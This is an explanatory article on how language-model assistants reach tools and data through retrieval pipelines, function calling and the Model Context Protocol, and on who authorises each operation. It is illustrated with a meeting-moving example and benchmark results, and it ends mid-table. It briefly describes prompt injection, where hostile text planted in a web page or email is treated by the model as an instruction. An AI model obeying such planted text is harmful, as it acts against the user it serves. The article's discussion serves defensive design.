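# How language models are connected to tools and data, and who decides which operations run

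## The parts of the system and the six decisions behind every operation

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also search the web, edit files and send messages, which they can do only because developers have put other software around the model. That software takes three main forms. Retrieval pipelines fetch documents for the model to read. Function calling lets a model write out a request that another program carries out. Standard protocols, of which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the main one, let an assistant from one company use tools from another. The developer's choice among them affects who decides whether an assistant opens a document or sends a message: the developer, the person using the assistant, the model, the company that runs the model, or an outsider who wrote a tool.

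### What a model can do by itself

A model's *context* is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. This includes the user's message, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or results that software has added. The model has no other information except what it learned in training.

A model therefore cannot open a file. It can write a request to open one, and if another program recognises the request and acts on it, the file's contents can go into the context for the next output. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, makes the same distinction for emails and database records, where the model can describe an action but only a tool can perform it. A model can write "I have moved your meeting" when no meeting has moved, because that sentence is also just text, so the user has to check the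 calendar to find out whether it has.

The *application*, which MCP calls the host, is the program that sends text to the model and handles what comes back. It might be a chat app, a programming assistant or a customer-service system, and people often call it an "AI agent" when it takes many steps in a row. The developer writes the application and the user works with it. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers, so the application sends the context there over the internet and gets text back. Outsiders write the tools that the application borrows and the web pages and emails that end up in the context. A hostile author can plant text in a web page or email that the model treats as an instruction (*prompt injection*).

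One person or organisation can hold several of these roles. Anthropic provides Claude and also develops Claude Code, a programming assistant built on it. Someone who scripts an assistant for her own inbox is both developer and user. The distinction still matters because a choice written into the software applies to every later conversation, while a choice made by clicking a button usually affects only one.

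An *operation* is any access to something outside the model, whether to read data or to change something. A *tool* is an operation that the application describes to the model by name, purpose and expected arguments, so that the model can request it. Model Context Protocol's introductory guide *Server concepts* describes a travel assistant with a typical tool, createCalendarEvent, which takes a title, a start date and an end date. A *tool call* is the model's structured request to run a tool with particular argument values.

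### Six decisions in moving one meeting

Suppose an office worker, Maya, types to her assistant: "Move Thursday's meeting with Daniel to Friday afternoon." Before her calendar changes and the assistant reports back, somebody or something has to settle six points:

1. what is reachable;
2. when access happens;
3. which operation runs, and with which arguments;
4. whether it has permission to run;
5. who runs it;
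6. what returns to the model.

The assistant can reach Maya's calendar only if the developer has built in tools for listing and moving events and Maya has linked her calendar account. If either step is missing, the assistant can only advise her on how to move the meeting herself. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study of public MCP tools, Stein (2026) calls the set of actions open to an agent its action space and points out that an agent can have several ways to reach the same data. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if it has the user's Google login, or through a tool for running code if it has the right access tokens. A list of tools can therefore understate what an agent can reach, since a browser tool gives it access to whatever the browser has logged in to.

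The developer, the user or the model can decide when data is accessed. If the application loads the week's calendar into the context whenever Maya starts a conversation, the developer chose the timing in advance. If it has an "attach my calendar" button, Maya chooses. The model might also output a request for Thursday's events because it can't respond to her message without them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification similarly sorts what outside programs can offer by who controls its use. Users control prompt templates, applications control data such as file contents, and models control tools.

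Even when a model has tools, the developer can control when it calls them. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a setting for this. By default, the model may call no tool, one tool or several. The developer can instead require at least one call, force a call to one named function, restrict the model to a subset of the tools, or prevent calls altogether.

The next decision is which operation to call and with what arguments. Maya may have two meetings on Thursday with people named Daniel, and "Friday afternoon" could mean one o'clock or half past four. The model chooses only in the sense that the text it writes determines which event and time the call contains. Ordinary mistakes can occur at this point, because a correctly formatted call can still name the wrong meeting. Developers can reduce such errors by following OpenAI's advice not to make the model fill in arguments that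 the application already knows. If Maya has the meeting open, the application can insert the meeting's identifier and leave the model to supply only the new time.

Permission has two layers. *Authorisation* consists of standing rules and credentials. For example, Maya's account may let her move meetings that she organised but not Daniel's. *Approval* is a decision about one particular call, such as when a box asks Maya whether to move this meeting to Friday at two. The developer largely decides whether she ever sees such a box. The tools section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards is a strong recommendation, not a requirement. The section doesn't prescribe a form of interaction, so one MCP application may ask Maya about every call and another about very few.

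The application usually runs the operation, with its code sending the change to the calendar service. A separate MCP server can also run it, and for some tools the model provider does. For instance, Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own infrastructure, where one request from an application can trigger several searches before any response comes back. This affects permission because an application can pause and check a call that has to pass through it, but it usually learns of a call run by the provider only afterwards. The developer's main chance to refuse such a call is when deciding whether to turn the tool on.

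A tool may return a bare confirmation, an error, or the full calendar entry with its guest list and notes, and the developer can trim what reaches the model. The returned text goes into the context and affects everything the model produces next, but the choice of what to return is easy to overlook because the operation seems finished. If the result shows that Daniel is busy at two, the model may write a new call for three o'clock, and its arguments and permission must be decided again. Anthropic explains that the model never sees the code behind a tool, only the tool's description and the result. If a faulty tool returns "done" without moving anything, the model will probably tell Maya that her meeting has moved.

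### Proposing, permitting and executing

A tool call is a proposal. A person or a rule permits or blocks it, and if it is permitted, a program executes it. OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* explains that, for functions that developers define, OpenAI's interface returns the model's request without executing it, and the developer has to write the code that executes it.

Course material from Aalto University in Finland describes the same division as one between capability and authority. A model may be able to suggest a call, but the surrounding program determines which tools exist, which arguments to accept, and whether a person has to confirm. Being able to fill in an expense form does not give an employee the power to release the money. Likewise, a better model may write more accurate calls to more complicated tools, but the developer and the user still decide what it is authorized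 to do.

If the application immediately runs every well-formed call, and its credentials cover the operation, the model's output alone determines what happens. Proposing and permitting a call are still separate steps in the code, but no check comes between them. Stein therefore treats an agent's autonomy as a matter of how people configure the system, separate from which tools the agent has. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa ask for the user's input at most steps, while a user can set Claude Code to take many steps from a single prompt, even in a mode named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reaches a similar view from usage data, describing autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that the model, the user and the product shape together. Nobody can say how autonomous a model is without specifying the application around it.

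Providers also train models to give some instructions more authority than others, which is easy to confuse with the authority to decide which operations run. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the core of the spec is a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users so that the model can resolve conflicts between them. OpenAI also wants its models to control real-world side effects carefully when their instructions leave gaps. This training affects what a model proposes, but it can't guarantee what runs, because it makes a behaviour likely, not certain. A rule in the application's code can block a forbidden call regardless of why the model wrote it.

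The code can also let mistakes through. A rule that lets Maya's assistant move any meeting she organised will allow a call that moves her meeting with the wrong Daniel. Whether an allowed call does what she wanted depends on how well the model understood her request and whether anyone checked the call before it ran.

### Reading, changing and undoing

A *side effect* is a change in the outside world that an operation causes, such as a sent email or a deleted file. Listing Maya's Thursday events has no side effect, but moving one of them does. This distinction is a natural place to start when deciding how much checking a call needs. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology brought together about 140 experts to discuss how to classify agents' tools. One scheme in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* classifies tools by what they may do (read only, write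 within constraints, or write freely) and by whether their surroundings are trusted. Retrieval from an organisation's own documents is at the mild end, because it only involves reading in a trusted setting. A model that operates a whole computer in an untrusted setting is at the other end, and an assistant that changes a calendar through a dedicated interface falls in between.

Reading can still do harm. It brings text written by outsiders into the context, along with private material that a later call can send elsewhere. The request itself may also disclose information. A web search for Daniel's name together with a medical condition gives both to the search company, even though it changes nothing in Maya's files.

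For operations that do change something, it matters a great deal whether anyone can undo them. A single call may have both reversible and irreversible effects. Maya can move the meeting back to Thursday, but if the calendar service has already emailed every guest, nobody can make them unread the message. Reversibility also depends on the surrounding system, since a deleted file can be restored if there is a backup. Stein cites incidents in which mistakes by agents in real use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The exposure is in a way worse, because a backup can restore a database but can't undo a leak.

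Irreversible calls seem to be a small share of the total. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. A typical example was an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The true share with human involvement is probably lower, because Anthropic's staff checked the classifications and found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The figures also cover only one provider's traffic, and because they count individual calls, they give great weight to programming sessions, with their long runs of small file edits.

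The supply of tools has meanwhile shifted towards those that directly modify something. Stein estimates that their share of MCP tool use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. He measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. The two findings are broadly compatible, since most of these tools support medium-stakes work like editing files, and people can generally reverse an edit.

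### Three ways to make the connection

A *retrieval pipeline* is software that searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the context. In the basic version, the developer decides in advance when the search runs and how it selects passages, and the model only receives the text.

*Function calling* is a model's trained ability to produce tool calls in a format that software can parse. The model proposes an operation and its arguments. Usually, the application then decides whether to run the operation and returns the result.

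The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard that lets applications discover and use tools, data and prompt templates from separate programs called MCP servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the application, rather than the servers, responsible for enforcing consent requirements and security policy.

A single product can combine all three. Maya's assistant might find her company's rules on booking rooms through a retrieval pipeline, move the meeting with a function its developer wrote, and reserve the new room through an MCP server that the building's management company maintains. The developer's software would select what the model reads about the rules, the model would propose the new time, and an outside company would have written the description the model uses to work out how to book a room.

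## Retrieval pipelines: software chooses what the model reads

Maya asks her AI assistant, "Can I book the boardroom on Friday afternoon?" The answer is probably somewhere in her company's thousands of pages of policies and wiki articles. The model wasn't trained on those pages, and together they may be too long for its context, so a retrieval pipeline picks out a few passages to go with her question. Developers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

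### From documents to an answer

Most of the work happens before Maya asks anything. The developer collects the documents, and software splits them into passages. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of search methods on company documents, used passages of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 100 tokens between neighbouring passages. The overlap helps keep sentences near a boundary whole, but a split can still leave a rule in one passage and its exception in another.

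An embedding model then turns each passage into an *embedding*, or vector, which is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands long. The model is trained to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. An index stores the vectors so that software can quickly find the ones closest to a query's vector.

When Maya's question arrives, the pipeline has to form that query. It can use her words as they are, or have a language model rewrite them. One popular method, HyDE, has a model write a short invented answer and searches with that, because an answer looks more like the passages than a question does. The pipeline embeds the query and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

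cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and Maya's question became (0.6, 0.8). All the vectors below have length 1, so the division changes nothing.

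| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Staff can book the boardroom through the office calendar." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| B: "The other meeting rooms seat up to eight people." | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| C: "Directors have the boardroom on the last Friday of each month." | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60 |

If the developer keeps the top two, the model receives A and B and generates an answer that Maya can go ahead. That answer is wrong if her Friday is the last of the month, but the model can't detect the error because nothing in A or B indicates that C exists.

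An older ranking method, BM25, compares words instead of vectors. A passage earns points for each query word that it contains:

points = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

N is the number of passages, n is the number that contain the word, and tf is how often the word occurs in this passage. The first factor is larger for rarer words. The second grows with each repetition but never reaches 1, and it is smaller for longer passages. The developer sets k₁ and b, often to between 1.2 and 2 and between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose 9 of 1,000 passages contain "boardroom" and 400 contain "meeting". With k₁ at 1.5, in a passage of average length, a single "boardroom" adds 1.86 to the score and ten uses of "meeting" add only 0.35. BM25 is therefore good at finding names and product codes, but a search for "boardroom" gives no points to a passage that only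 says "the directors' suite", which an embedding might match.

Many pipelines run both searches and merge the lists. Cosine scores and BM25 points are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed using only the ranks:

RRF(p) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of p), summed over the lists

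Suppose BM25 ranks the passages C, A, B, with C first because it contains both "boardroom" and "Friday". A gets 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325, C gets 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323, and B gets 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320. The top two are now A and C, so the model receives the exception. Cormack and colleagues chose the constant 60 in a pilot and found that the exact value mattered little. Across their pilot and later tests, fusion beat the best single ranking by about 4 to 5% on average.

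A *reranker*, a model that reads the question and a candidate passage together, may then reorder the shortlist. Reading them together is more accurate than comparing two vectors computed separately, but too slow to do for a whole collection. The reranker can't add passages that the first search left off the shortlist.

Finally, the software puts the remaining passages into the context with instructions. Wang and colleagues told the model to answer only from the supplied context and to say so if the context wasn't enough. For citations, the developer can label each passage and ask the model to write the supporting passage's label after each claim. The application then turns the labels into links.

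The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who meant something more specific by it. Their system calculated the probability of an answer y to a question x as

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

where z runs over the few best passages. The retriever supplies p(z|x), the weight of each passage, and the language model supplies p(y|x,z), the probability of the answer given that passage. If one passage has weight 0.7 and makes an answer 90% likely, and another has weight 0.3 and makes it 20% likely, the answer gets 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. The system searched 21 million passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and got 44.5% of a standard set of questions exactly right, against 36.6% for the best listed model that answered from memory. Lewis and colleagues also trained the query encoder and the language model together. Developers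 now mostly take a finished model and put all the passages into one context, so the sum has disappeared from most systems that carry the name.

### Who decides in a fixed pipeline

The developer chooses nearly everything about the search, from the documents in the collection to the number of passages kept. Maya supplies only the words of her question. The model can't influence the search, because it produces its first word only after the search has finished.

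This stays true when the pipeline contains language models. With HyDE, a model writes the text of the query, but the developer's code calls the model at a fixed point, and the model can't skip the search or ask for a second one. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) therefore counts pipelines with rewritten queries as static. Some pipelines also have a router, which decides whether a question needs a search at all. The router in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares each question with a list of example questions that should trigger a search and a list of those that shouldn't, so whoever writes the lists in effect makes the decision in advance.

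A fixed pipeline is easier to control. The same question over the same index normally retrieves the same passages, so a developer can log them and find out why an answer went wrong. But the pipeline's settings are chosen for questions in general. The two-passage limit determined Maya's answer, even though whoever set it wasn't considering her situation.

### Filtering by permission

A company usually has access lists for its documents, but the index contains text copied from all the documents. If the search ignores the lists, an employee can ask about salaries and get an answer drawn from a file she isn't allowed to open. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, warns that vector similarity can bring up sensitive material that ordinary application permissions would hide. Asking the model to keep the material secret is a poor fix because the text is already in its context.

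The pipeline should therefore remove forbidden passages before it ranks the rest. This order affects the quality of answers as well as secrecy. Suppose Maya may not read passage A. If the pipeline takes the top two passages, A and B, before filtering, only B is left. If it filters first, it can take both B and C, and Maya also learns about the directors' Fridays from C.

Access control is harder in group conversations because everyone sees the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval must therefore respect the access lists of all participants. If Maya asks a question in a channel she shares with Daniel, the search should cover only documents that both may read. The paper also argues for strict enforcement over defences that only make leaks less likely, such as filtering the model's output. The results for *ARBITER* (2025), which uses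 a language model as the permission filter, support this view. The system enforced access correctly 85% of the time on synthetic data, and the paper acknowledges that such a system is not yet ready to deploy. A 15% error rate is far too high for salary files when an ordinary access list can give an exact answer.

Even a pipeline that applies the lists may be using old ones. Many indexes store a copy of each document's permissions and refresh it on a schedule. If Maya leaves the finance team on Monday and the refresh runs on Sunday, she can search finance documents for six more days. Similarly, a document shared with her on Monday won't appear in her searches until Sunday, and the assistant may tell her that it doesn't exist. Checking the shortlist against the live permissions removes documents she can no longer read, but it doesn't add the ones the search left out. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented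 Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, describes such a check just before the text reaches the model. It adds that a model can sometimes infer a secret from several passages that are harmless on their own, which document-by-document lists can't prevent.

### When the model runs the search

In *agentic retrieval*, the application offers search to the model as a tool. The model writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the change as giving the agent control over when, what and how to retrieve. For Maya's question, the model might read passage A, then check for exceptions by searching for "boardroom Friday restrictions". That search would probably return passage C.

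| Decision | Fixed pipeline | Agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| What is reachable | Developer chooses the collection | Developer chooses the collection |
| When access happens | Developer's trigger | Model, up to a limit set by the developer |
| Which operation and arguments | Developer's code, using the user's words | Model writes the queries |
| Whether it is permitted | Access lists | Access lists |
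| Who runs it | Application or search service | Application or search service |
| What returns to the model | Developer's ranking and cut | Developer's ranking and cut, for each query the model writes |

The model now makes the second and third decisions and influences the last, but the developer still sets the limits. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave one agent tools for listing folders, finding files that contain an exact string and reading a file. The string search returned at most 30 file names, the reading tool returned only the first 8,000 characters, and the agent could call the model at most 80 times per question. Permission filtering also has to stay in the search code, because a model that writes its own queries will sometimes search for material the user isn't allowed to see.

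A system can also split these choices between two models. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* makes the search component an agent that other applications can reuse. This agent chooses what to retrieve, so the model that writes the final answer has no more control over what it reads than it would in a fixed pipeline.

### How the approaches compare

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared a fixed pipeline, which had a router, HyDE and a reranker, with an agent that could only search or answer. They used public collections of financial questions, general questions, factual claims to verify and posts from an English grammar forum. On finance and grammar, the agent was slightly better at deciding whether a question needed a search. On factual claims it was much worse. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and unnecessary searches, was 64.6, against 87.9 for the router. Its recall of 49.3% implies that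 it skipped the search for about half of the claims that needed one, although Ferrazzi and colleagues describe the error as searching too often.

The agent wrote better queries. On a 100-point measure of how close the top ten results come to an ideal ranking, it averaged 55.6, against 52.8 with HyDE and 50.3 with the user's own words. On the two collections where the researchers tested reranking, however, the fixed pipeline scored 49.5 and the agent 43.9, below even plain search at 45.5. The agent could search again to improve its results but did so only 10% of the time, and about half of the documents were the same as before. It also used 3.3 times as many input tokens and took 1.5 times as long.

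The size of the collection seems to matter even more. Wang and colleagues asked 500 questions about a synthetic company, using the same model throughout, and enlarged the collection in 28 steps from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The collection contained the relevant documents from the start, so each step only added more to search through. The scores below, out of 100, combine correctness and completeness.

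| Method | 1,144 documents | 42,587 documents | 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 74.7 | 61.2 | 50.5 |
| Agent searching the files | 77.4 | 58.9 | 30.7 |
| Embeddings, one search | 58.1 | 40.7 | 29.9 |

The agent's small lead in the smallest collection is within the margin of error, and the agent used 39 times as many tokens per question as BM25. In the largest collection, the agent fell nearly 20 points behind. It had trouble finding documents but not understanding them. In a sample of 150 questions over the full collection, the agent found at least one relevant document for 39% of questions, and BM25 did for 72%. The agent scored 85.9 on the questions where it found one, and BM25 scored 73.8 on the questions where it did.

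The researchers then gave the agent BM25 in place of its folder and string-search tools. On the same 150 questions, the agent scored 69.4 with BM25, compared with 36.9 when it searched files and 54.8 for BM25 alone. It also used about a ninth as many tokens as it did when searching files. This suggests that the two approaches work best together, with software ranking the whole collection and the model deciding what to look for next.

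BM25's large lead over embeddings may not carry over to other collections. The questions contained exact names and terms, and the researchers had included documents that were similar in meaning but factually wrong, both of which favour matching by words. When they paraphrased the questions for two small collections, BM25 stayed ahead of embeddings but fell behind the file-searching agent. The embedding model was small, and so was the language model by current standards. The agent's score also depended heavily on the software around it. The same model on the same files scored 86.3 in the researchers' own agent program and 43.9 in OpenAI's Codex.

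A third option is to skip the search and load whole documents into the context. Someone still chooses the documents, but no ranking step can drop a paragraph the model needs, such as one that states an exception. *SagaScale* (2026) tested this on questions about full-length novels. Agentic retrieval beat a single search for nearly all models, with a top score of 64.8%. But GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 series, the best models with million-token context windows, did better when they read the whole book than with agentic retrieval. Most other models got worse as the text grew.

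Earlier studies disagreed about whether retrieval or long contexts work better. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) attributes this mostly to the models tested, since weaker models handle long texts badly and gain more from retrieval. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the LaRA benchmark. It also reports that long contexts did better on reasoning and comparison, while retrieval was more reliable at getting models to refuse questions that the text couldn't answer. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), long contexts suit evidence spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval suits a few scattered facts, provided the search finds them.

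A company like Maya's can't replace search altogether with long contexts. Wang and colleagues' full collection came to about 600 million tokens, some 600 times what a million-token context holds. A sensible compromise is to use search to find the handbook and then load all of it.

### Missed, outdated and unsupported

Finding one relevant passage is much easier than finding all of them. Even in the smallest of Wang and colleagues' collections, BM25's top five results included at least one of the passages needed to answer the question for 94.7% of answerable questions, but included every needed passage for only 56.4%. Maya's question requires finding everything relevant, because she needs both the rule and the exception.

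Keeping more passages helps only up to a point. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* cites several studies in which answers first improved and then got worse as passages were added, because irrelevant ones distracted the model. The number needed can also be very large. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), two facts lay in a text of a million characters, and an embedding search had to return 920 pieces, more than a fifth of the text, to be sure of covering both.

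Better training of the embedding model can't remove the problem entirely. Imagine four passages whose two-number vectors lie around a circle. The two closest to any query are always neighbours, so no query can bring back an opposite pair without something in between. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query must score all of that set at least 2γ above the rest. The vectors then need at least

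d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

dimensions. The reason is that each set needs its own query vector, these vectors have to keep a minimum distance from one another, and only so many fit in a space of d dimensions. With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need 3,296, while most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000. Real users will never ask for every possible set, so the theorem doesn't show how often a search will fail in practice. It does mean that some combinations of documents may be out of reach however Maya words her question. An agent can get round this by searching for the rule and the exception separately.

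Outdated documents can lead to wrong answers even when the search works. An old boardroom policy covers the same subject as the new one and may use almost the same words, so both cosine similarity and BM25 will rank the two close together. Wang and colleagues tested for this with 326 "traps", documents on the right topic but with the wrong version, date or decision. Developers can delete superseded files, store dates with each passage, or rank newer versions higher, but someone has to know which version is in force. *AGL-1* recommends recording the version of every source that a search returns, which at least lets a company trace a bad answer to an old policy. The index can also lag behind changes to the documents, as it can with changes to permissions.

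Even with the right passages, the model may write something that they don't support. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Those answers came from the model's training, so linking them to a retrieved passage would have been misleading. Agents may be more prone to unsupported answers. Wang and colleagues found that when the collection didn't contain the answer, models given a single set of passages tended to decline, while an agent that kept searching could settle on an answer without evidence.

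For this reason, developers need to test the search and the answer separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, pairs search measures such as Recall@k, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top k results, with "faithfulness" scores for whether the answer follows from the passages. Software can easily confirm that a cited passage exists and that a quotation matches it. Judging whether the passage supports the claim takes a person or another model, and that model can also make mistakes. Maya's wrong answer would pass all of these checks. It cites passage A, which does say that staff can book the boardroom, so she has no reason to look for passage C.

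## Function calling: the model proposes and the application runs

In agentic retrieval, a model uses function calling to search a document collection. The model writes the search request and the application's code runs it. Looking up an order, moving a meeting and checking the weather work the same way.

### One call from question to answer

Maya asks her assistant, "Will I need a coat in Paris today?" The developer has given the assistant one tool, with this definition:

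```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current temperature and conditions in one city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "City and country"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["city", "unit"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

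The value of "parameters" is a JSON schema. JSON is a common text format for structured data, and a schema specifies which fields a piece of JSON must have and which values they may take. Here the city can be any text, the unit must be one of two words, and a call must contain both fields and nothing else.

The application sends this definition to the model provider along with Maya's question. OpenAI says its software inserts the definitions into the system message, which holds the standing instructions, in a syntax the model was trained on. The model therefore receives a tool as a few more lines of text, which take up room in the context and which the developer pays for as input. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, partly because models choose more accurately from a short list.

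Nothing in the context gives today's weather, so the model will probably write a tool call. Once software has parsed it, the application has a record like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": {"city": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}
}
```

Maya didn't mention France or Celsius. The model filled in both because they were likely, but France is wrong if she is in Texas, an hour's drive from the town of Paris there.

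The application's code finds the function with that name, sends the two values to a weather service and gets back 9 degrees and rain. It adds this result to the conversation under the identifier call_1. If the model requests the weather in Paris and Bogotá at once, the identifiers show which temperature belongs to which city. The application then sends the model the whole conversation again, including the definition, the question and the call. The model can now use the result to write, "It's 9°C and raining in Paris, so take a coat."

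### The loop, and where the application can step in

The second output could also have been another tool call, for example to get tomorrow's forecast. Applications therefore run a loop:

```
context = instructions + tool definitions + question
repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(context, settings)            # CHOOSE tools and settings
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
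        return output
    for each call in output:
        arguments = parse(call.arguments)
        arguments = fill_in(arguments)           # CHANGE the arguments
        if allowed(user, call.name, arguments):  # CHECK the call
            result = run(call.name, arguments)
            result = trim(result)                # CHANGE what the model reads
        else:
            result = "Refused: " + reason        # REFUSE the call
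        add result to context under call.call_id
return "Stopped after 20 steps"
```

The check can be a rule in code or a question to the user. It comes after the application has filled in or altered the arguments, so that it covers the call that will run. The application still needs to return a result for a refused call. Otherwise the model has no information about what happened and may tell Maya that the job is done.

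The loop needs a limit because models sometimes repeat a failing call. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model providers, describes an example from its own test runs on its *τ²-Bench* page. An airline assistant built on GPT-4o mini tried to book a flight with payments that didn't add up to the ticket price. The booking tool returned the same error each time, and the model sent the identical call dozens of times until the test stopped it at 200 steps. An application can catch this much earlier by comparing each call with the previous one.

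An output without a tool call isn't always an answer. In Anthropic's interface, every response includes the reason the model stopped. The application continues the loop while that reason is "tool_use". Other possible reasons are that the model finished, hit the length limit or declined to continue. If it hit the length limit, its last sentence or call may be incomplete.

### How models learned to write calls

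OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was an early example of a model trained to use tools. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with a few commands, such as searching, following a link and quoting a passage. People answered questions with the same commands, and the model was trained to imitate what they did. OpenAI then used people's comparisons between answers to select better ones.

ReAct (Yao et al., 2022) could work without such training. Its prompt contained a few worked examples, each showing some reasoning, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the result. The model continued the pattern, and a program then had to find the action in free text, which failed if the model had strayed from the format. Anthropic now advises developers to use a tool call instead of writing code to extract a decision from the model's prose.

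Toolformer, by Schick and colleagues at Meta (2023), had a model produce its own training examples. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, software ran them, and a call stayed in the training data only if

loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

The loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the words that come next, so it is low when the model predicts them well. For example, in the sentence "Seven of us split the 84 euros, so we each paid 12," if the model gives "12" a probability of 0.1 by itself and 0.8 after seeing a calculator's result for 84 / 7, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.22. That drop exceeds a threshold of 1, so the method keeps the call. Nobody had to label when a calculator was useful, but the method kept only calls that helped to predict text, which sending an email doesn't do.

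In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API. It had trained new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a function would help and to write the arguments as JSON, so developers only had to send the function definitions. Other providers adopted similar formats.

Training affects which tools a model uses well. Anthropic publishes schemas for common tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact schemas. Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own tools for the same jobs, and recovers better from errors. The provider therefore has some influence over which operations happen, even when the application runs all of them.

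### Forcing the arguments into shape

A trained model usually writes valid arguments, but it may occasionally leave out a field or invent a unit. *Constrained decoding* prevents this. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software normally picks one of them according to those probabilities. With a schema in force, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid JSON, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

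new p(token) = p(token) / sum of p over all allowed tokens

Suppose the model has reached the value of "unit", and each unit is a single token.

| Token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| celsius | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 |
| fahrenheit | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 |
| kelvin | 0.3 | no | 0 |

In OpenAI's API, developers can set the "strict" field in a function's definition to make calls follow the schema reliably rather than on a "best effort" basis. OpenAI recommends always using it. Strict mode doesn't support every JSON Schema feature, and OpenAI currently disables it when a fine-tuned model makes several calls at once. For tools that take free text instead of JSON, developers can supply a grammar, such as one that accepts only dates in a particular format.

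The guarantee covers only the form of the arguments, so a call for "Paris, Texas" is valid even if the user meant Paris, France. Constrained decoding can also hide a problem. Suppose a physicist asks for the temperature in kelvin, but the schema allows only "celsius" and "fahrenheit". The model may give "kelvin" a probability of 0.90, "celsius" 0.08 and "fahrenheit" 0.02. Constrained decoding excludes "kelvin" and rescales the other two, which raises "celsius" to 0.8. If "celsius" is chosen, the application receives a valid call with no sign that the schema ruled out the model's most probable answer.

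Strict mode also requires the schema to list every field as required. If Maya asks about the weather without naming a city, the model can reply with a question about which city she means. But once it has started to write a call, it has to put something under "city". A developer can let the model leave a field blank by adding "null" to the field's allowed values.

In one of OpenRouter's test runs, a customer wanted to remove a passenger from a booking. The small model Llama 3.1 8B began with a call to change a reservation, using a reservation number the customer had never given and a passenger named John Doe who appeared nowhere in the airline's data. The arguments were wrong, but the call matched the schema. An application could have caught the error by checking whether the reservation belonged to that customer.

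Developers can still use schemas to rule out some mistakes. In OpenAI's example, a light switch function has two true-or-false fields, "on" and "off", so a model could set both to true. Replacing them with a single field whose value is either "on" or "off" makes that call impossible.

### What the settings take from the model

The developer can choose different tool-call settings for each request, and each setting leaves the model with different choices.

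| Setting | What the model may output | What it still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | No call, one or several | Whether to call, which tools, the arguments |
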